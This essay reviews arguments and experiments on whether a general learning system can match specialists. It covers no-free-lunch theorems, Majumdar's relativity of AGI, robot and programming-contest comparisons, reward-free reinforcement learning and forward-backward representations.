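Two experiments tested language models for the same preference. In the first, researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i runs from 0 to 3. GPT-3, a model released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in the largest version than in much smaller ones. Part of the preference comes from the design of the network, not just the training text, because in the second experiment untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings also produced repetitive sequences of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones.

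Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a larger one that did better on a large dataset, and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination did well on both sizes without anyone having to choose between the networks, although people often suppose that small and large datasets need different learners. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which inductive biases to build into a model.

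This evidence has a selection effect, because the datasets were ones somebody thought worth collecting, and people rarely publish random data for others to predict. The experiments show that many problems people care about share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle them, but they are weak evidence about problems nobody has tried. The shared bias is not always the right one, either. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure.

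### Wolpert's answer

In 1997 Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems facing any practitioner would certainly not have a flat distribution, and in 2020 Wolpert described the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions. He objects to inferring that a particular algorithm will do well on real problems just because they are not uniform. The last two columns of the mug table are equally uneven, yet repeating the last label succeeds in one and fails in the other. Wolpert also proved that all search algorithms still do equally well if we average over all possible distributions of problems. In a paper on free lunches in coevolution, Wolpert and Macready drew the practical lesson that beating random search takes knowledge of the problem.

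Wolpert says that people who use program length to refute the no-free-lunch theorems are assuming a distribution that favours short programs. This objection is fair against a purely mathematical argument, but Goldblum and colleagues also measured real data and found that it favours the kinds of patterns their networks tend to learn.

The remaining dispute is whether success on past problems is a reason to expect success on new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it can't be the ultimate reason, because learning which bias works is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that assigns to every number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those whose rule returns that same number survive. After days on which the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have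 rules that get those three right. But if all rules were equally common at first, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. Evolution could produce learners only because some rules were more common than others at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry caused this imbalance, since molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

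This is David Hume's problem of induction, and it affects every prediction equally. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have usually done better, but there are as many possible universes in which Jones's suddenly take the lead as universes in which Smith's stay ahead. Nobody can solve Hume's problem with a theorem, but someone who relies on experience when hiring a professor has no special reason to ignore it when judging a learning algorithm.

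### What kind of bias is general?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticize explanations like Goldblum and colleagues' more specifically. Classical learning theory has theorems about simple *classes* of rules, which show that if a learner chooses from a small enough class, its success on the training data is a reliable guide to its success on new data of the same kind. Newer explanations say that a network chooses from an enormous class but picks a simple individual rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good predictions. They think the familiar name makes a substantial assumption look like established method.

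The number example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows that the size of a class of rules is little help in deciding whether to use it. One class contains the 361 straight-line rules on the numbers from 0 to 18, and another contains the 361 cubic rules that begin x³ − 4x². Both contain a rule that fits the three observations. The theory gives the same protection against being misled by the training data in either case, but no basis for choosing between the classes.

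Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favours whatever is short in *some* description language, so a bias towards simplicity doesn't distinguish a good learner from a bad one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that training a network to keep its weights small is already a strong preference for short programs, which supports Goldblum and colleagues' claim about networks.

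These criticisms weaken the explanation more than the finding. An image network that can learn about flight delays has a bias that works across at least two very different domains, whatever we call that bias. Someone building a household robot may only need to know that a bias has worked on a wide sample of similar problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues prefer a bias that depends explicitly on the information the learner already has. They measure the length of a program that may consult all the information available to it. For example, a reader who knows where to find a copy of *Hamlet* needs only the description "Text of Hamlet", not the full text. Their ideal predictor, which no computer can run, favours programs that are short in this sense. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. The learner's existing knowledge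 largely replaces the choice of reference machine that Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments required.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that a learning method can also be general if people supply a suitable bias for each application. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that turns data into predictions by itself, so all its assumptions must be built in. Many standard algorithms also need a *model* from the user, which is a set of candidate rules for the problem at hand. Such an algorithm can be guaranteed to find one of the better rules in whatever set it receives. PUFF similarly combined MYCIN's reasoning method with new rules about lungs.

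### Majumdar's four blanks

Angshul Majumdar draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "this system is AGI" is undefined unless the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a budget of resources such as time, memory and data. Majumdar then defines AGI, relative to those four things, by nine requirements, including learning new tasks quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks, using tools well and knowing when one is likely to fail. The basic requirement is breadth. An agent meets it if it has at least a specified probability of reaching a set score on a task drawn from the distribution, for example a 95% chance of scoring 0.8 or more.

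Majumdar's *relativity theorem* is that one agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. A robot that folds towels well but irons badly passes when the only task is folding towels and fails when the only task is ironing. The proof is correct about breadth, but nobody would call a distribution with a single task a test of generality. The proof also doesn't cover other requirements, such as benefiting from tools.

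The point is clearer with ordinary distributions. Suppose a robot reaches the required score on 96 of 100 chores. If all chores are weighted equally, it fails 4% of the time, which is within a 5% tolerance. In a household that does the four chores it fails twice as often as each of the others, it fails about 7.7% of the time (8/104) and no longer qualifies.

However, the dependence on weights disappears if the agent has no weak task. Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest possible average score, over all distributions on a finite family of tasks, is its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this as evidence that no claim of generality can be independent of the distribution. But it also means that a robot scoring at least 0.8 on every chore will average at least 0.8 in every household, however the chores are weighted, and will meet the breadth requirement in all of them.

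The *fragility theorem* is about small changes in the distribution. Suppose a robot is allowed to fail at most 5% of the time, and there is at least one chore it can't do. If we keep 94% of the old distribution and put the other 6% on that chore, the robot fails at least 6% of the time, which is over the limit. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can stop an agent from counting as AGI, but the proof works only for a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. If the robot never failed under the old distribution, a 3% shift leaves it failing 3% of the time, and it still qualifies.

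How large a shift in the weighting of chores it takes to push a robot over its failure limit depends on how far below the limit it starts. If the limit is 5% and the robot fails 4% of the time, moving slightly more than one percentage point of weight from chores it can do to chores it can't will put it over. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the robot is exactly at its limit.

A theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar requires that a disturbance, such as rewording an instruction, rarely make performance much worse, and allows a certain rate of exceptions. According to the theorem, the requirement fails whenever there is any chance of a much worse result. But if rewording makes performance much worse on 1% of tasks and the tolerance is 5%, the robot meets the requirement. The argument is valid only when the tolerance is zero.

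Majumdar also argues that no finite set of trials can settle whether an agent is AGI for every possible distribution. This is true of agents very close to the limit, since telling a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01% takes a huge number of trials. Larger differences are easier to detect. A robot that fails on 6% of chores would complete 50 randomly chosen ones without a failure only about 4.5% of the time, so an examiner could usually tell it from one that never fails.

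The last main result uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar infers that an AI system can't reliably certify its own generality. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop. But if the list of chores is finite and each has a time limit, an examiner can run the robot on all of them and count how many it completes.

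Majumdar's demand for a specification still holds despite these problems, but it requires clearer claims and doesn't prevent anyone from building a system with a wide range. It rules out the claim "it can do anything", which has no list of tasks, pass mark or limit on training. A seller could instead promise a score of at least 0.8 on every chore in a published list, after no more than an hour's instruction for each. That promise specifies the family of tasks, the score and the training limit. The seller can leave out the task weights because the promise is the same whatever they are.

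## Whether generalist systems do worse than specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a robot able to pass every chore on a published list would still fold towels worse than a machine built only for towels. In their example, one AI folds laundry and also works out the three-dimensional shapes of protein molecules, a task known as protein folding. They think such a system is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either task, so they would build two systems.

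Apart from the no-free-lunch theorems, their main reason is limited resources, which they also cite against general intelligence. A system that concentrates on one job should do it better than one that divides its resources among several. They see a parallel in biology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. They accept that methods relying on more computing power tend to beat methods relying on domain knowledge, and they don't mean that engineers must write expert knowledge into each specialist, as Feigenbaum's group did. But they expect a system for proteins to benefit from concentrating on proteins, however little its builders know about them.

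### Sharing one network

*Negative transfer* occurs when training on one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for space in a network, or that pull its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in different directions. Suppose a robot has a single setting for grip force, and a china mug needs 8 newtons while a paper cup needs 2. A specialist trained on only one of these objects would learn the right force for it. If a generalist trains on both equally often and minimises the average squared error, the opposing pulls leave the setting at 5, so the robot drops the mugs and crushes the cups.

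The conflict disappears if the network can tell mugs from cups and has enough capacity to learn a separate setting for each. The tasks may then help each other, since a robot that can find the rim of a mug has already learned much of what it needs to find the rim of a cup. Whether a second task does harm depends on how much the tasks have in common, how easily the network can tell them apart and how much capacity it has.

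Some large models reduce interference by *routing*. A *mixture-of-experts* network contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that learns during training to send each piece of the input to a few of them. For example, one of the models adapted for programming contests in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. This reduces computation, but the other 27 billion still take up memory.

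Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as a sign that sharing has limits, and they say these models do best by specialising internally. They may be right about the parts, but the whole system is still general if it handles a wide range of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that generalists will do worse than specialists, but they make an exception for generalists that recover specialisation internally, through routing or separate modules. With that exception, any generalist that matched a specialist could count as a hidden collection of specialists, so no result could refute the prediction. It becomes testable if we compare whole systems and ignore how they divide the work inside.

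### What to keep equal

The result also depends on what the experimenters keep equal. Suppose a laundry has a fixed amount of compute for training robots to fold ten kinds of garment. It needs to know whether one network trained on all ten would do better than ten networks that split the compute. This equal-compute comparison tests whether breadth itself worsens performance.

If a laundry has 100 recorded demonstrations of shirt-folding, it needs to know whether a robot that has practised other jobs will learn more from them than a robot with no experience. Both robots get the same shirt-folding data, so the comparison tests whether experience with other jobs helps.

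If the laundry just wants to buy the best shirt-folder on the market, it can compare finished products. But that comparison won't show whether generality helped or hurt, because the better product may simply have had more money spent on it.

### Equal compute

Specialists outperformed a generalist in an experiment with a simulated robot hand. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained ten specialists, each on a different object, for 1,000 updates each, and one shared network on all ten objects for 10,000 updates. The total amount of training was therefore equal, and the reward and network settings were the same. The specialists succeeded in 94.3% of final tests on average, while the shared network's success rate was 56.0% at the end of training. Interference between the objects is a likely cause of the gap, though the ten specialists together also had ten times as many parameters.

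The researchers then trained another generalist on recordings of the specialists' successes, and it reached 68.3%. It had only the sensory information that a real hand would have, whereas the specialists also had exact information from the simulator. The remaining gap of 26 percentage points therefore reflects both the generalist's breadth and its more limited information about the scene.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for generalists. The researchers started with π0.5, a general robot model that could already pick up objects in simulated homes about 30% of the time, and let it practise by trial and error on between one and 144 tasks. Each task was to pick up a particular kind of object in a particular scene. Versions that practised a single task did slightly better on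 it than versions that practised many. But with the same amount of practice data, one joint run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs to achieve a similar improvement. The tasks had a lot in common, and the model could attempt them all before the extra training began.

Joint training also helped with unseen tasks. With the best method, success rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects, while training on a single task often made the model worse at others. The gains were larger for objects that resembled the ones in training, so training with spatulas seems to have helped with forks and knives. The same method made the model worse at picking up wine bottles. On a second, much more varied set of tasks, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no gains on unseen tasks.

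Neither experiment gives a single specialist the generalist's whole budget, which would be the strictest test of the claim about limited resources. But in the robot-hand experiment, each specialist beat the generalist with a tenth of that budget. So breadth can be a disadvantage when one network must learn several difficult skills from scratch, but it can save effort when the tasks are similar and the network already has some relevant ability.

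### Equal data for the task

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) tested whether training on other tasks helps a robot learn a new one. The team trained a broad model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of the team's own tasks. For each test task, it then fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the broad model on that task's demonstrations, and trained a single-task policy from scratch on the same demonstrations. On real robots, each policy attempted each task 50 times in each condition. The order was random, and the judges didn't know which policy was running.

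Without fine-tuning, the broad model did about as well overall as the single-task policies in simulation, and worse on real robots in normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the data, which may have contributed to this. After fine-tuning, the broad model beat the single-task policies overall in simulation and on real robots, even on tasks not in its broad training. Its advantage was greater in unfamiliar conditions. It was significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks in normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions.

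Fine-tuning also needed less data. On five complicated simulated tasks, the fine-tuned model matched policies trained from scratch while using less than 30% of their demonstrations. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them.

The winning policies had broad training but did specialised jobs, and the team itself calls them specialists. The result is a reason to train a laundry robot on more than laundry, but not to use the same policy for laundry and breakfast.

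*DM0* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice, because its specialists and generalists start from the same broadly trained model. Its developers used a set of 30 table-top tasks from *RoboChallenge* (2025), such as stacking bowls and plugging in a network cable, which real robots attempt ten times each. They trained one version of the model for each task, and one for each of four types of robot on the demonstrations for all of that robot's tasks. The single-task versions succeeded 62.0% of the time and the multi-task versions 37.3%.

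The training budgets differed, however. The number of processors, the batch size and the number of training steps imply that each specialist was trained on between 1.3 million and 4.8 million examples. Each shared policy was trained on about 12.8 million, spread over all its tasks.

| Robot | Number of tasks | Success of separate policies | Success of shared policy | Shared policy's training examples per task |
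|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 | 6 | 72% | 58% | 2.1 million |
| Franka | 2 | 95% | 25% | 6.4 million |
| ARX5 | 11 | 62% | 45% | 1.2 million |
| ALOHA | 11 | 51% | 20% | 1.2 million |

On the ARX5 and ALOHA robots, the shared policy had less training per task than any specialist, so part of its shortfall may come from too little training. Too little training can't explain the Franka results, where the shared policy had more training per task than any specialist and still did far worse. But those results come from only 20 attempts, and one of the two Franka specialists had extra training signals about its progress through the task.

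The same test shows how unequal data can exaggerate the disadvantage of training one model on many tasks. Versions of π0.5 trained separately for each task succeeded 42.7% of the time, against 17.7% for versions shared across tasks. *RoboChallenge* describes a setup in which a separate policy learns from all the demonstrations for its task, while a shared policy gets only about 50 from each task. The shared π0.5 still beat the separate version on some tasks.

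### The best system available

In his 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong drew on comparisons between finished systems. Researchers had thought about general intelligence since the field of AI began in 1956, but the successes had come from narrow systems. Machines had mastered chess without understanding anything else, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driven cars through traffic. Armstrong still believed that general intelligence was possible, but thought this record should make people less confident about it. He asked whether a generalist's performance might be "pitifully inadequate as compared with a specialist".

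Armstrong illustrated the worry with an imaginary scale from 0 to 100 for each of three abilities: social, spatial and scientific. A system's power is the product of its three scores. If a system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as one with 100, 5 and 5, the specialist is the better choice, with a power of 2,500 against 1,000. He also supposed that combining the scores (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain might give only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. If the two could combine without loss, the scores would be (100, 100, 5) and the power 50,000. The case for specialists in this model therefore depends on how badly the abilities interfere with one another.

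Armstrong himself offered the counterarguments that people might build a good generalist by connecting specialists, or build a system that was good at writing specialised programs. In the comments, Wei Dai argued that people can master fields their ancestors never faced, a point Yudkowsky later made against Chollet. Armstrong attributed much of this ability to the slow build-up of knowledge in human society.

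The record since 2014 is more mixed. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which in 2021 set a new standard for predicting protein structures, with a design and training tailored to that one problem. AlphaFold is a strong example of a specialist being the best system available, but it doesn't show what a general system would have achieved with the same data and computing power.

Programming contests provide a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company adapted o1, a general model, for contests. On Codeforces, a site that rates programmers by their contest results, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807. Engineers then designed a procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose which to submit. This raised the rating to 2214,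 better than 98% of competitors.

OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without that procedure. On the 2024 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, the specialised o1 scored 213 points out of 600. With the same limit on submissions, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but reliable program and check its faster one against it, which served part of the purpose of the hand-built procedure. But o3 was also trained with much more computing power than o1. The comparison shows that a newer general model can outperform an older specialist, but it doesn't show whether o3 would beat a specialist made from o3.

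Ficek and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, found a similar pattern with newer models. They trained a small general model on programming problems and worked solutions, which raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 48.5%. That was higher than the 45.5% scored by a general NVIDIA model that uses about 18 times as many parameters at each step. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66.0%. When Ficek and colleagues trained their larger model for contests on solutions written by GLM-5.2, it scored 59.4%, still lower than GLM-5.2 itself.

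Allowing many attempts changed the result. During the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of the larger model that submitted ten programs at a time, used the scores to improve its next attempts and stopped at the contest's limit of 50 per problem. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. This is a strong result for a specialised system, but a fair test of the specialised training would put GLM-5.2 through the same procedure, because such procedures can greatly improve a general model's results. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, a general model, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems with an added method of generating and selecting programs.

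On one demanding test in theoretical physics, a general system scored so high that a specialist system could do little better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from 11 areas of the subject. A typical one would take a world expert in that area about a day or less, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Chandra and colleagues didn't test a system built for physics, but with web access such a system could have beaten Astra by at most one problem. It might still be cheaper to run.

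Some of the calculations also show how a generalist can make its own specialised tools. One task is to calculate a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole. The expected solution is to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them numerically. Armstrong suggested in 2014 that a general system might work this way, although he doubted that a general ability to write programs could exist.

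AI agents have also solved major problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation" conjecture. Chandra and colleagues describe these agents as language models with access to tools, but don't say how much of their training was for mathematics. The results don't settle whether a broad system or a mathematical specialist is better at mathematics.

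For robots, the answer varies between tests. In *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a single policy for each type of robot succeeded 45% of the time on the 30 table-top tasks, up from 37.3% for the best shared policies four months earlier. An earlier set of specialists, π0.5's separate policies, succeeded 42.7% of the time. The best set, DM0's, was still well ahead at 62.0%.

Physical Intelligence has tested Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about laundry. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) compared one general model with separate models that the company had trained by trial and error to make espresso, build boxes or fold laundry. Without extra training for any of these jobs, the general model performed about as well as the specialists overall, and it completed more boxes and more items of varied laundry per hour.

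Some of the general model's success came from the specialists, because its training data included recordings of them at work. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots working by themselves, the model did worse on every job in that comparison, especially in speed. It also did worse without labels for each recording's speed, quality and mistakes, which help the network distinguish good examples from bad ones instead of averaging them.

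One AI can therefore fold laundry as well as a laundry specialist and also make coffee, at least when it has specialists to learn from. This is weaker evidence that one AI could match specialists at both laundry and work on proteins, because those tasks have much less in common and practice at one is less likely to help with the other.

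## Whether an agent can be prepared before its task is known

The general model that folded laundry and made coffee had trained on recordings of both tasks. A harder test of generality is to prepare an agent before its task is specified. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in this field make the test precise by fixing an environment, letting the agent act in it without any reward, and only then revealing the reward.

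Suppose a robot lives on a three-by-three grid of squares. At each step it tries to move north, south, east or west, and on one wet square it sometimes slips and stays where it is. After ten steps the episode ends and the robot returns to the door. During training it can walk about, but nobody tells it which squares are good. Then its owner announces a reward, such as one point for every step at the charger, or one point for every step by the window and minus two for every step on the rug. The robot now knows the goal and has to act well with little or no further practice.

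### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the algorithm makes up its own rewards. For each square and each time step, it gives one point for being in that square at that step and nothing otherwise, and uses a standard learning method to find policies that get there. On the nine-square floor, this makes 90 practice tasks. The algorithm then repeatedly picks one of the resulting policies at random, follows it for an episode and records every move and its result.

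In the planning phase, the robot stays still and the algorithm counts the outcomes of its earlier moves. If the robot tried to leave the wet square 200 times and slipped 40 times, the estimated chance of slipping is 20%. Once the owner announces a reward, a planning method such as value iteration uses these estimates to find a policy. Value iteration starts from the last step and works backwards, choosing the best action in each square given the reward the robot can still earn afterwards. If the owner then announces a different reward, the algorithm has to calculate a new policy, but the robot doesn't have to walk around again.

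Let S be the number of states (here, squares), A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible total reward. Jin and colleagues proved that after enough episodes, the robot can, with high probability, get within ε of the best total for every reward anyone names. A number of episodes proportional to H⁵S²A/ε² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Doubling the length and width of the floor quadruples S, which multiplies the main term by 16.

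They also proved that, in the worst case, every method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. When the learner knows the reward from the start, about H²SA/ε² are enough. Not knowing the reward can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed by the number of states. In the example behind this proof, one action can lead to many states, and a learner that doesn't know which of them will matter has to learn the probability of each. The nine-square floor is easier because a move leads either to the next square or nowhere. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) found no such increase for linear environments, where a known list of features determines both the results of actions and the reward. The owner can then choose only rewards that those features can express.

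Some states are too hard to reach for the robot to learn much about them, but Jin and colleagues showed that it can ignore them. If no policy has more than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a square, even a large share of the points there would add almost nothing to the expected total.

The guarantee covers any reward, but only in the environment the robot explored. If the owner moves a bookcase afterwards, the recorded counts may be wrong. The reward must also depend on information included in the states. If they include only the robot's position, the owner can reward time at the sink but not clean plates. Including whether each of 20 plates is clean would multiply the number of states by about a million, and S² by about a trillion.

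### Learning a set of skills

Another way to prepare is to learn several policies in advance and choose among them once the reward is known. *Unsupervised skill discovery* trains a set of policies, called skills, so that an observer who sees where the robot is can guess which skill it is using. To do this, the training maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states the robot visits.

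In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out which rewards these skills are useful for. They described each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the reward depends only on the state, these shares determine how much reward a policy earns. The shares for all possible policies form a geometric shape, whose corners are the policies that are not mixtures of others. Every such reward has a best policy at a corner, and the policy at each corner is best for some reward.

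Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the learned skills all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But with S states and A actions, there can be as many as A^S corners and, apart from special cases, at most S distinct skills. With nine states and four actions, there are up to 262,144 corners but at most nine distinct skills, and training more would only produce duplicates.

A flat with three rooms shows how the method can miss a useful policy. Suppose the robot can follow only these three policies and mixtures of them:

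| Policy | Kitchen | Bedroom | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly kitchen | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly bedroom | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| More bathroom | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Skill discovery keeps the first two skills and drops the third because an observer would too often confuse it with the others. But the third is best for an owner who cares only about the bathroom. A robot limited to the first two will spend 10% of its time in the bathroom instead of 30%.

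In one sense, the skills still provide the best starting point. Suppose an opponent picks the reward that is worst for the robot, and the robot then adjusts its shares of time, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that starting from the average of the skills minimizes the worst possible sum of lost reward and adjustment penalty. In the flat, the average is 45% kitchen, 45% bedroom and 10% bathroom. By the standard measure of difference between distributions, each of the two skills is 0.45 bits away from this average, while the dropped policy is only 0.22 bits away, so the robot incurs a smaller penalty for moving from the average to the dropped policy than to either skill.

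This result assumes that the robot can directly change its shares of time in one exact step. A real robot has to gather data and work out which changes to its network would produce the new behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised and somewhat unrealistic, so the theorem is weak evidence that skill discovery is the best preparation for real learners.

### One network for every reward

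*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced *forward-backward representations*, which aim to produce a good policy for any reward without planning or further training. The method separates where a policy takes the robot from how much the owner values those places. Suppose that under some policy the robot will spend four of its next ten steps at the charger and one on the rug. If each step is worth one point at the charger, minus two on the rug and zero elsewhere, the policy earns two points. If the owner changes the rug to minus five, the policy earns minus one, which can be calculated without running the robot again.

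A complete table of future visits for every policy would be enormous, so the method compresses it into two networks. The backward network B gives each state a list of d numbers. The forward network F gives another list of d numbers for each combination of a current state, an action and a policy. To estimate how often the policy will visit a state, the method multiplies that state's list by F's list entry by entry and adds up the results. The estimate gives later visits less weight and is relative to how common the state is in the training data.

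When a reward r arrives, the agent turns it into a list of numbers z, and z selects the policy:

z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the states s in the training data

action in state s = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

To reach a particular state, the agent sets z to B of that state. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the two networks are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for whatever reward the owner gives.

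Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that the method is exact only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. This is 36 for the nine-square floor, but infinite for a robot whose joints move continuously. With any smaller d, the method's estimates of the best achievable total are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged that some information about the reward is lost. In their experiments, the agents still moved sensibly over long distances but did not distinguish well between nearby rewards.

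Training is also circular, because F describes where the policies lead and the policies are defined by F. In an environment with only three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. They proposed a simpler version that learns only where the data-collecting policy leads, then improves on that policy once. It scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 24%, but it may fall short on tasks that need several rounds of improvement.

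### Humanoids that take a reward, a pose or a motion

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues at Meta (2025) used forward-backward representations to control a simulated human body. Their model, Meta Motivo, is a *behavioural foundation model*, which means it learns a broad range of behaviour first and is given its task when it is used. It accepts a reward, a pose to reach or a motion to copy, and turns each into a z.

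The original method tends to collapse to a few poor policies when the body is hard to control. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added a second training signal that favours movements like those in about 29 hours of recordings of people. The recordings had no task labels. The researchers then compared two sizes of model with the best methods trained separately for each task:

| Request | Number of tests | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters | Best method trained for each task |
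|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a reward (average total) | 45 rewards | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
| Reach a pose (success rate) | 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Copy an unseen motion (success rate) | 990 motions | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Preparing for an unknown task therefore lowered performance considerably, especially on poses. But the smaller model took only about 12 seconds to find a policy for a new reward and run it for 300 steps. A planning method with access to the simulator scored 17.8% higher on rewards but took at least 30 minutes for the same number of steps.

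The reward scores also understate how useful the behaviour was. Fifty people watched clips of the smaller Meta Motivo model and of a method trained for each task. They judged that the two succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, and that Meta Motivo looked more human in 83% of cases. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what to do with the arms, but the model could learn this from the recordings of people.

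*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The researchers trained one model in simulation, varying the robot's weight and the floor's friction so that the model would cope with the real world. Using that model, the robot walked, danced, crouched and got up after being dragged to the ground. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. These demonstrations on a few selected tasks show that the method can work on hardware, but not how often it succeeds.

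The environment still matters, as Li and colleagues showed by fixing an extra 4 kg to the robot's torso and having it stand on one leg. With its original z, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds. After they searched for a better z, without changing the network, it stood for more than 15 seconds. The model had therefore learned a behaviour that suited the heavier robot, but finding it took further trials.

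Later work addresses some gaps in these models. *OMG* (2026) describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero as operating close to the level of individual movements, and adds a system that turns words, audio or human movements into motions for a robot to follow. Forward-backward methods also depend on varied experience, which Touati and Ollivier assumed some other method would collect. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to collect such experience for robots that train in simulation.

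### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Jin and colleagues showed that an agent with a good enough record of its environment can plan for any reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something close to the converse in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

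Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that there are at least two actions and that the chances of each action's results never change. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's chance of achieving a goal can fall below the best possible agent's by at most a fixed percentage of the best agent's chance. If this percentage is 10% and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

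In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, an examiner could ask the robot to aim for either at most 20 slips in 100 attempts to leave the wet square or more than 20. The robot shows its choice by its first move, and a capable robot will usually choose the more likely outcome. By changing the number 20 and noting when the robot's choice changes, the examiner can estimate the chance of a slip without watching the robot walk.

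The longer the goals an agent can handle and the lower its failure rate, the more accurate the recovered model must be. For an outcome with probability P, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the maximum number of subgoals and δ is the maximum failure rate. If an action works 80% of the time and the agent fails at most 10% of the time on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true probability. With goals 100 times as long, it is within about 0.6 points.

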